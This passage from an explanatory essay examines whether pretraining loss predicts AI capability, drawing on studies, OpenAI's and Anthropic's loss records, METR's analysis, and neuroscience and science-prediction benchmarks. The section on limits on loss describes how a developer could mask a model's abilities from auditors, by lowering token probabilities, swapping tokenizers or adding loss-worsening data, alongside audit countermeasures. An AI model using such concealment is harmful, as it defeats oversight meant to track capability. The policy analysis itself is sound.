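These two studies tested base models with little or no extra training. Ivanov's regression instead linked the loss of base models to the scores of the reasoning models built from them. Pachocki had proposed comparing developers' models by loss, and Ivanov wanted to examine the objection that post-training would keep making models more capable even if their loss stayed the same.

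The regression has the form

score = a + b × loss + c × release date.

Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (the coefficient c). That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. For scale, Epoch AI puts the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points on its Capabilities Index.

Loss tends to change with release date, so the regression can separate their effects only because models released around the same time differ in loss. If a small recent model has the same base loss as a large older one but scores higher, the regression attributes the difference to release date. Loss and date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, which doesn't show how much loss would account for alone.

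The 52% is not a reliable measure of post-training's share of progress. The date term would also pick up better pretraining data, if those data raised test scores without lowering loss on Ivanov's texts. Random errors in measuring loss would tend to make loss look less important and date more important. And the 6.9 points describe all 19 models, whereas the 13.3 points describe only the best ones at each date.

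Ivanov measured loss on separate mixtures of web text, code and miscellaneous material, each made from three datasets newer than the models' training data. The mixtures gave nearly the same result because the models' losses on them were strongly correlated. If a model's loss on code is roughly a constant plus a multiple of its loss on web pages, replacing one with the other changes b but leaves c almost the same. OpenAI's own loss figures used code, and a critic argued that this favored recent models because developers now train them on more of it. Ivanov's result partly answers that criticism. Losses on individual datasets were not always so strongly correlated, so a single narrow dataset could still have given a different result.

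Small changes to the method did not change the 52% figure much. Using only one developer's models sometimes changed it more, although 52% always stayed within the margin of error. This is weak support for the figure, because margins of error grow when so few models remain. Ivanov also left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too big for the available machine.

The sample includes only nineteen open models, so the same split may not hold for the leading closed ones. The models also come from a period when developers could both lower loss and improve post-training. Ivanov calculates that if the result carries over, capping loss could at most halve the pace of progress. But a cap would change what developers do. They might put more effort into post-training and speed up progress at fixed loss, or they might find that the easy gains from post-training run out without better base models.

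### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

Researchers can build models that have the same loss but different abilities. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial sentences from a random grammar, so they could calculate the lowest achievable loss, 3.196. They trained models to fill in hidden words in these sentences, then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

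| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained to be bad for the classifier while keeping its loss low | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had a perfect loss but the worst scores. It gave the right probability for every hidden word, but it did not represent the sentence's structure in a form the classifier could easily use. No model could have beaten it on a test that depended only on predictions. The experiment is relevant to real systems because post-training also works by changing a model's internals, and two models that predict equally well may not benefit equally from it.

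Ordinary differences in model size and training length had a similar effect. At almost the same loss, larger models scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones, depending on the dataset. Models also kept improving on the classification tasks when the researchers continued training after the loss had stopped falling. However, none of these models had more than 730 million parameters, and the differences were clearest near the lowest possible loss, which Liu and colleagues say models cannot currently reach on real text. The experiment shows that models with equal loss can differ in ability, but it gives little idea of how large that difference is among today's models.

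For models trained in the usual way, the choice of data may matter more than these details. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on other texts and on test tasks. They found that the pretraining data determined this relationship, while the model's size, tokenizer and architecture generally had little effect. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use this result to support a working rule that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, even if those abilities can't be predicted in advance.

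That rule would let a developer choose between two designs by training both on the same data and comparing their losses. It doesn't apply to models from different companies, which train on different data. It is also based on losses for test tasks, and a lower loss on a task's answers doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers.

Forecasting a particular test score is even harder. A downstream scaling law is a formula that predicts a large model's test score from the losses and scores of smaller ones. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that just 18 of them (39%) had scores that improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, moved erratically, rose and then fell, got steadily worse or showed no trend.

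Details of the setup can also change the relationship between loss and test scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that scores on a common-sense test improved smoothly in one study but rose and then fell in another, which had offered fewer answer choices. In one study, scores on a set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. Huang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by averaging scores across several tests and excluding poorly trained models. The straight line they found is therefore better evidence about broad ability than about any single skill.

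### When the test text favors one model

Comparing models trained on different data is also difficult, because each will best predict text like its training data. Suppose model A was trained mostly on online forums and model B mostly on textbooks, and they have the following losses.

| Text used for measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forums only | 2.80 | 3.00 |
| Textbooks only | 2.60 | 2.30 |
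| 90% forums, 10% textbooks | 2.78 | 2.93 |
| Half forums, half textbooks | 2.70 | 2.65 |

Model A looks better on the mostly-forum mixture and model B looks better on the even one, although neither model has changed. Someone interested in science questions would probably want B, but would choose A if they compared the models on text that came mostly from forums.

Lourie, Hu and Cho found a real case of this with C4 and RedPajama, two large training collections. Among models with the same loss on text like C4's, those trained on RedPajama scored higher on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, but among models with the same loss on code in 100 programming languages, those trained on C4 scored higher. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code, which lowers a model's loss on code without helping it much in conversation.

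Training data have also changed a great deal over the years. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of design and text. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, rather than by loss on a fixed text, and accepted the extra noise.

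By this measure, better data reduced the computing power needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. So at this scale, most of the progress came from changes in data, which also make losses hard to compare. However, the models were small, and Patel and Han think that carefully selecting data may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text as well.

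Ivanov's models were all recent, so their training data probably differed less from model to model than training data from 2019 differs from that of 2025. This may be another reason the choice of text mattered so little in that study.

### A penalty for confident mistakes

Even loss on the test's own answers can rank models wrongly, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. For example, a model that answers every yes-or-no question with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time would have a loss of 0.61. A second model that is always 99% confident and is right 80% of the time would have a loss of 0.93, despite being more accurate. At that confidence, it would have to be right about 87% of the time to match the first model's loss.

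Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, worked out this trade-off and then looked for it in a small model. They trained the model to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. The training strings had up to 16 digits, and they saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps. On new strings of similar length, the correlation between the copies' losses and scores was −0.94, so loss predicted scores well. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, so copies with higher loss tended to score better. The most accurate copy on these long strings had one of the worst losses.

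The model in this experiment learned one artificial rule, so the result may not apply to general language models. It is still a reason for caution about science in particular, because research involves cases unlike those in the training data, and loss stopped being useful in this experiment when the cases became unfamiliar.

Veličković and colleagues also proved a version of the dilution problem. For a broad class of language models, if a model can copy some very long string with near certainty, it must copy another string wrongly with almost no effect on its average loss.

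### Forecasts from expert solutions

If average loss hides the important tokens, a forecaster can examine those tokens more closely. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ran 18 reasoning models over worked solutions to hard problems. At each token they recorded, for example, how uncertain the model was and whether the solution's next token was among its top five guesses. Ten such measures, each combined with eight ways of weighting the tokens, gave 80 numbers for each model and test. They used scores on four tests to learn to combine these numbers into a ranking, then checked the ranking on two others.

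The table shows how well each method's ranking agreed with the models' actual ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Test | Loss on web text | Ranking from worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in many fields) | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad professional knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
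| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| USACO (competition programming) | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.81 |

The comparison favors the new method, which learned from other test scores while loss did not. When the researchers used the same scores to pick one of the 80 numbers, the average fell to 0.54. They most often picked the number that measures how frequently the model's top guess matched the solution, with extra weight on rare words. An existing method that calculates loss on worked solutions instead of web text reached only 0.33, so choosing more relevant text was not enough. Three AI models wrote the "expert" solutions, so some of the new method's success may come from detecting models that reason in a similar style.

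The average of 0.36 for loss may be lower than Ivanov's close fit would suggest because Patel and colleagues appear to have measured the loss of the finished reasoning models, whereas Ivanov used their base models. Post-training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text, and if different methods do so by different amounts, they will change how the models rank by loss. The low average is therefore good evidence against judging finished models by their loss on web text, but much weaker evidence against judging base models that way.

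Several of the tests in these studies cover science. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, MMLU includes physics, chemistry and biology, and GPQA has questions meant to be hard even for people with advanced training. All of them use written questions whose answers the question writers already knew. None requires a model to predict the result of a new experiment or decide which experiment to run.

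Even within written science, it is unclear how well loss predicts scores as the questions get harder. Loss tracked MMLU scores closely in Huang and colleagues' study but predicted GPQA scores poorly in Patel and colleagues' study. The difficulty of the questions could explain this, but so could the difference between base models and finished ones. Measuring the base-model losses of Patel and colleagues' 18 models would help separate the two explanations.

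## OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss records

Outsiders cannot calculate the loss of the strongest models, because their developers keep the weights private. Two of those developers published their own figures. Pachocki released OpenAI's on November 22, 2026, and Kaplan answered with Anthropic's on December 4.

OpenAI's record includes a model that solved open problems in mathematics. Such problems are a harder test of whether loss predicts scientific performance than exams are, because nobody had written down the solutions for a model to learn. OpenAI also measured loss on computer code, so any link between that loss and mathematics is indirect.

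### Code that OpenAI kept out of training

OpenAI has tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Starting with GPT-3.5, it has measured loss on a fixed sample of its internal code, which it keeps out of training. Because the code is private, a model is unlikely to have memorized it from the internet. But nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement, and one company's code is a narrow sample of text.

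KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026, in German) describes how Pachocki associates each level of loss with abilities that appeared around it. In the table below, "chain of thought" means the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
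| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful chain of thought, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | about 2.2 or less | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not specified |

The numerical differences are small, even between models with very different abilities. GPT-3.5, the first ChatGPT model, gave the correct token a probability of about 37% on average (the geometric mean). The model with a loss of 0.76, which solves problems mathematicians could not, gave it about 47%.

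Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks because models soon reach the top of any particular benchmark, while OpenAI has used the same loss measure for years and has seen new abilities follow each decline in loss. But Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the values are not comparable between companies. Loss doesn't identify what a model can do. It also doesn't reflect most progress after pretraining. Chain of thought greatly improves a model's abilities but does not lower its loss, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) also reports. And nobody knows the lowest loss any predictor could reach on this code.

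That unknown minimum affects how much progress a given drop represents. The table shows what a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would mean under three guesses at the minimum.

| Lowest possible loss | Excess loss at 0.76 | Excess loss at 0.69 | Share of the excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 15% |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 44% |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 64% |

The next step is a modest improvement in the first case and removes most of the remaining error in the last. OpenAI's loss record is consistent with all three cases.

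### Solved problems in mathematics

Pachocki recalls in the essay that almost as soon as OpenAI switched to the model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems began to appear one after another in a Slack thread.

OpenAI's published results come from many parts of mathematics. One model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI explains that points in a line give n − 1 such pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. The best earlier arrangement gave n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. That exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this must happen in every arrangement. The disproof means that some arrangements have exponents that do not approach 1.

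OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes new limits on how densely equal spheres can fill space and on the size of error-correcting codes. It also constructs a non-sofic group, roughly one that finite permutations cannot approximate, which settled a central question in group theory. Another result disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that algebras built from certain groups uniquely determine those groups. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

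These are successes at a task very different from imitating text, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what mathematicians tend to write. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI released versions of the ten results for the proof checker Lean.

The ten results are weaker evidence about loss, because they depended on more than a low-loss base model. OpenAI's systems reached them through long reasoning, which loss doesn't measure. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). A base model with the same loss might have produced nothing of value if asked for a proof in one attempt.

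OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten solved problems, at the token prices of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, but Willison points out that it also did not disclose how many problems it spent that much on without success. Solving ten problems out of 20 would show much greater ability than solving ten out of 2,000, so plotting performance against loss would require a success rate.

### Abilities matched to losses afterwards

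Yudkowsky remarked in Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and this applies to the mathematics results. OpenAI observed that a model with a loss of 0.76 solved open problems and then recorded the number, but it had not forecast that value. Anyone can match abilities to losses afterwards, because both are listed in order of time.

An earlier comment on *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* made the same complaint about straight-line plots of bits per character, which don't show when a model will acquire a particular ability. The comment suggests that the curve may be smooth because it averages over hundreds or thousands of separate skills, each of which the model learns rather suddenly.

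Long proofs are another reason a small improvement could have a sudden effect. If a proof has 200 steps and an error in any step ruins it, the chance of success depends on the reliability of each step as follows.

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all 200 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 98% | 2% |
| 99% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 82% |

Real models check and revise their work, so their errors are not this simple. But the calculation shows how proofs could go from nearly impossible to routine while average loss changes only slightly. The change would come at a different point for a 20-step proof than for a 2,000-step one. A forecaster would therefore need to know how loss affects the reliability of each step and how many steps the unsolved problem requires. The number of steps is usually unknown until someone solves the problem.

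Pachocki's expectation for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 has the same limitation. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear there and thinks that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet, so almost any impressive new ability would fit the expectation. The range also has no obvious significance. It contains 0.693, the loss at which perplexity equals 2, but the same model would have a different loss with a different tokenizer.

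Pachocki also expects that an avalanche like the one in mathematics could conceivably reach pretraining research as soon as 2027, with a series of fundamental advances in how developers train models. This expectation is easier to check, and if loss falls through the range without those advances, that would count against using loss in this way.

### A much steeper decline in 2026

How soon models reach a loss of 0.70 depends on which part of OpenAI's record one extends. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plots the losses of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates and fits two connected straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Falling from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take about five or six months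 at the faster rate and roughly three years at the slower one.

The factor of seven is imprecise. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the acceleration at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The earlier line also averages very uneven progress. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Don't Worry About the Vase points out that it barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception.

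One explanation for the steep decline in loss is that OpenAI applied several delayed improvements at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed the problems, it could apply the research it had accumulated and use computing power that had become available in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. gw is not certain of this explanation but treats it as the default, and criticizes METR for leaving it out. If it is right, part of the steep decline is catching up, and loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

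A change of tokenizer could also have distorted the record. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published losses may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary generally splits text into fewer tokens, each of them harder to predict. If the new tokenizer used 950 tokens where the old one used 1,000, the loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.96 for a model that predicted the code as well as before. An uncorrected switch might therefore have hidden real progress after GPT-4, making the middle of the curve look too flat. It would not explain the later drop unless OpenAI had switched again, to a tokenizer that splits code into more pieces.

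Newer models may also have trained on more code. Raschka names the share of code in the training mix as a possible source of future pretraining gains. As with the models trained on RedPajama, more code in training would lower loss on code without necessarily helping elsewhere. It could also explain some of the new abilities, because finding security flaws and writing machine-checkable proofs both involve code. If so, the added code would have caused both the falling loss and those abilities, and the connection between them might not extend to chemistry or biology.

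The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. The small size matters less for comparing models, because all the models are tested on the same code, so an unusually difficult sample raises all their losses and leaves most of the difference between them intact. The sample would be more misleading if recent training data happened to resemble that code more closely than older data did.

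Techkoll reports that, according to METR's update, Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's account, since a company with no backlog should show a milder acceleration. But Anthropic does show some acceleration, so OpenAI's backlog is probably not the whole explanation.

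Larger training runs do not obviously account for it either. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports his statement along with Anthropic's loss curve. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation instead of date, which would separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods.

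### Equal losses and unequal scores at the frontier

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Only the curve's shape can be compared with OpenAI's, because the two companies measure loss on different data. Kaplan's main argument, however, relies on pairs of models from the same company. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures, with scores from Anthropic's own capability index.

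| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicted code better than the others but scored 12 points below o3. Across the four models, the correlation between loss and index score is close to zero. This rules out a fixed conversion from loss to ability, but the correlation is not an estimate for models in general because Kaplan chose these models to make a point. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

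*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Ivanov found that open models' scores kept rising at equal loss, and the OpenAI pairs show the same pattern more sharply. The pairs date from when OpenAI was first applying large-scale reinforcement learning to reasoning, so the score gap between models of equal loss may have been unusually wide.

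Better pretraining still seems to have helped. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. If the two models' post-training was equally effective, a small drop in loss produced a considerable gain in score. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 also has a much lower loss and an index score well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The unreleased model's post-training may also have improved.

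Pachocki answers the reinforcement-learning objection in the essay's opening by arguing that later methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. On this view, GPT-4o and o1 differ because OpenAI made better use of what pretraining had produced. The history in the first table gives this view some support, since OpenAI built its reasoning models only after GPT-4 had made chain of thought useful.

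Kaplan's figures do not refute that view, but they limit its value for forecasting. If nearly equal base models can yield systems of very different ability, a forecaster needs to know the quality of the post-training as well as the loss. The remaining disagreement is about how much post-training can improve a model before it needs a better base. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that current base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, scientific ability would still rise a long way after loss stopped falling.

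### Loss and ability sped up at different times

At OpenAI, faster drops in loss did not coincide with faster gains in ability, as they should have if falling loss were the main source of new ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in its Capabilities Index to 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat then. When its loss began to fall steeply in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor METR's own version showed a matching change, according to the METR note that Techkoll reports.

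The acceleration also came at different times at different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, breaks the index down by developer. The apparent industry-wide acceleration in 2024 came mostly from OpenAI, whose rate of improvement roughly doubled. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations may reflect the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning. The data are sparse, but on this reading changes in post-training explain the timing better than changes in loss do.

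METR's researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest how to reconcile the two records. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from writing more tokens, for instance by reasoning at length. Progress in using more tokens can raise benchmark scores while base-model loss hardly changes. Models can use many tokens on the tests behind the capability indices, so the indices reflect both kinds of progress. The index could then rise steadily through 2026 if pretraining improved faster while gains from longer reasoning slowed. The researchers present this as a possible explanation in a note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

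The steep decline in loss might instead mostly reflect better prediction of code like OpenAI's, which would do little to improve scores on the broad set of tests in the indices. This explanation is less favorable to loss as a predictor of performance. The same models' losses on several other kinds of text, such as biology papers and legal documents, would help distinguish it from METR's explanation.

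### Limits on loss

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until people are better able to understand and monitor AI behavior. Developing a successor to current chain-of-thought monitoring might be one milestone for crossing them. Larsen and colleagues support such limits as one part of a slowdown but expect companies to keep discovering better training methods while a limit holds, so progress could jump if it ended. Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Both problems arise because loss measures only one of the ways models become more capable.

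Under a limit, a developer would also have an incentive to make its model look like a worse predictor than it is, and could do so easily. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 90% and the developer lowers that to 80%, the loss on the token more than doubles, from 0.11 to 0.22, but the model's first guess stays the same. Larsen and colleagues describe subtler methods, such as using an unusual tokenizer, training on something other than next-token prediction, or training on data that worsen the loss in ways that are hard to undo. Some of these could also be ordinary research decisions, so auditors might struggle to tell whether a developer was hiding its model's abilities. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training code and data and use further training to bring out hidden abilities. They also think an independent organization could fairly easily build a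 shared dataset for comparing companies.

### One model, very different success rates

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents completed the research work that staff handed to them. In October, they finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. A single number leaves out how much success varied by type of work. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs a finished model for its users.

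The rise from 23% to 46% is consistent with a link to loss, because it came while OpenAI's loss was falling steeply. But post-training and the agents' software were also changing, and the tasks that staff chose to hand over may have changed too. The difference between the two kinds of task is harder to reconcile with the idea that loss predicts performance in detail. A base model has only one loss on OpenAI's code, but the success rates of OpenAI's agents differed by 54 points between the two kinds of task. The agents succeeded less often at writing code, even though that task seems closer to the text on which OpenAI measures loss.

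That could mean that serving code is harder. It has to work with many other programs and run fast on expensive hardware, whereas an agent monitoring a training run often has to recognize a familiar problem. Human working time is a common scale for comparing such tasks. According to KIberblick, METR estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. But two tasks that take a person the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

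The standard for success can change the result just as much. On SWE-CoWork, a benchmark of software work in a simulated company, the best coding agents passed nearly two-thirds of the individual tests but fully completed only 8 of 101 tasks, according to KIberblick. Those agents would be useful to someone who needed partial drafts to improve, but they would rarely produce finished software. Their base models' loss is the same whether the agents are scored on tests passed or tasks completed.

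## Predicting the results of experiments

OpenAI measured loss on its own code and then looked for abilities in mathematics and research, so its results mostly show that loss and these abilities improved over the same years. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, a neuroscience test that links loss and ability much more closely because a model's loss determines its answer to each question.

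### Picking the less surprising abstract

Each BrainBench question consists of two versions of an abstract that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. One is the original. In the other, a neuroscientist has kept the background and methods but changed the findings, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning "decreases" into "increases". The altered abstract must still make sense. The model has to pick the original, so guessing would score 50%. It reads each version separately, and the one with the lower perplexity counts as its answer.

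Neuroscientists wrote 200 of these pairs, and GPT-4 produced another 100. On the human-written pairs, 15 language models averaged 81.4% accuracy, while 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%. Experts did only slightly better, at 66.2%, on the topics they knew best. The models also scored higher than the experts on GPT-4's pairs.

A model trained on the original abstracts would assign them lower perplexity even if it couldn't predict the results. Luo and colleagues checked for this by comparing each text's perplexity with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A text that is hard to compress but has low perplexity has probably been memorized. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, and the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, papers known to be in a model's training data often looked the same as papers known to be absent, so the check seems unable to detect a text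 that appeared only once in the training data. Better evidence comes from a small model that the team trained from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, none of which could contain the answers. It scored 72%, well above the experts.

The team also trained Mistral 7B further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. Its perplexity on the correct abstracts fell sharply, but its score rose by only 3% (five or six questions out of 200). The team's significance test compared perplexities before and after the training, not the number of right answers, so it confirms that loss fell but not that the model became better at predicting results.

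### The difference between two losses

A model's loss can fall a lot without adding many correct answers, because most of the drop applies equally to both versions of an abstract. For example, the two versions of a 200-token abstract might differ in one token, with the original reporting that a drug "reduced" fear in mice and the altered version reporting that it "increased" fear.

| | Model A | Model B |
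|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the 199 shared tokens | 500 | 400 |
| Probability of "reduced" (true) | 60% | 30% |
| Probability of "increased" (false) | 30% | 60% |
| Perplexity of the original | 12.21 | 7.43 |
| Perplexity of the altered version | 12.26 | 7.41 |
| Answer | Original (right) | Altered (wrong) |

Model B is much better at predicting neuroscience prose, but it gets the question wrong. The shared tokens add the same amount to each version's total loss, so they cancel. The remaining difference is ln(0.6/0.3), or 0.69 nats, which is only 0.0035 nats per token averaged over the abstract. In real pairs, changing a finding also changes the probabilities of the words after it, so a model may assign a higher probability to the wrong version at first but to the right one by the end.

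BrainBench therefore comes close to measuring loss on the outcome tokens alone, which largely avoids the dilution problem. Models' high scores on it are evidence that they learn something about experimental results from predicting text, but not that their average loss predicts how much they have learned.

### Small models and reversed text

Comparing models of different sizes gives a better idea of how much average loss matters, because among models with the same design and training data, larger ones generally have lower loss.

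| Model | Parameters | BrainBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, trained only on neuroscience | 124 million | 63% |
| GPT-2 design, trained only on neuroscience | 774 million | 72% |
| TinyLlama, base model | 1.1 billion | 70.5% |
| TinyLlama, chat version | 1.1 billion | 65.5% |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | 82.5% |
| Average of the 15 main models | 6.7 to 180 billion | 81.4% |

Scores rose with size among the GPT-2 models, but TinyLlama scored slightly below the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 despite being larger. Models with 7 billion parameters scored about as well as much larger ones. Lower average loss seems to have improved scores up to a point and then made little further difference. Phi-3 scored better than its size would suggest, which Luo and colleagues attribute to its carefully selected training data.

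The chat versions of the main models also scored lower than their base versions. BrainBench derives a model's answers from its next-token predictions, which post-training makes worse. The chat models may therefore contain as much knowledge of neuroscience as the base models, but their perplexities reflect it less well.

The smallest model in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (Luo, Sun and Love, 2024) matched the experts after training on about one-seventh as much text as the original GPT-2, but only with a tokenizer built for neuroscience, which keeps more technical terms whole. The original GPT-2 reached 63.5% after further training on the same papers. A model trained only on neuroscience would presumably predict web pages badly, so its loss on neuroscience papers should predict its score better than its loss on web text does.

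Even a model's loss on text from the right subject may not predict its performance. For *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained three sizes of GPT-2 on the same neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order, then gave them reversed BrainBench questions. At every size, the backward model had significantly higher perplexity than the forward one, both on held-out papers and on the correct abstracts. The backward models still did slightly better on BrainBench, though the difference could easily be chance. The smallest backward model matched the experts and the largest beat them.

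This result does not cleanly separate loss from performance, because the two directions used different tokenizers, which shared only about two-thirds of their vocabulary, so their perplexities are not strictly comparable. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a more basic problem. With the same tokens, a model that had learned the true probabilities would have the same perplexity in both directions, because the probability of "ice melted" is the same whether one multiplies the probability of "ice" by that of "melted" given "ice", or the probability of "melted" by that of "ice" given "melted". The paper attributes errors in earlier forward and backward comparisons to their experimental setups.

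The accuracy comparison is also imprecise. With 200 questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the forward models. Still, it shows that a model can have noticeably higher measured loss without being much worse at predicting results.

### Predicting results without seeing them

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), mostly at the data company Scale AI, built a harder test called *SciPredict*. It has 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, taken from papers that first appeared after March 2025. Experts described each experiment's setup and what was measured, but left out the results. Models had to predict the results without searching the web.

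About 40% of the questions are multiple choice. One asks whether white-faced or brown capuchin monkeys are more tolerant of each other and better at opening puzzle boxes (the answer is brown for both). Another 32% ask for a written prediction, which an AI model grades against criteria written by experts. The remaining 28% ask for a number. One asks how many points lower a tendon-damage score will be in rats given a drug in a gel than in rats given the gel alone. Any answer from 4 to 6 is correct.

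The 15 models, which date from 2025 or earlier, scored between 14% and 26%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 25.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 23.1%, GPT-5.2 20.6% and human experts 20.3%. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and left the rest blank would score roughly 10% to 13%, so the weakest models did only slightly better than that. Experts did worst in chemistry, scoring 8.8%.

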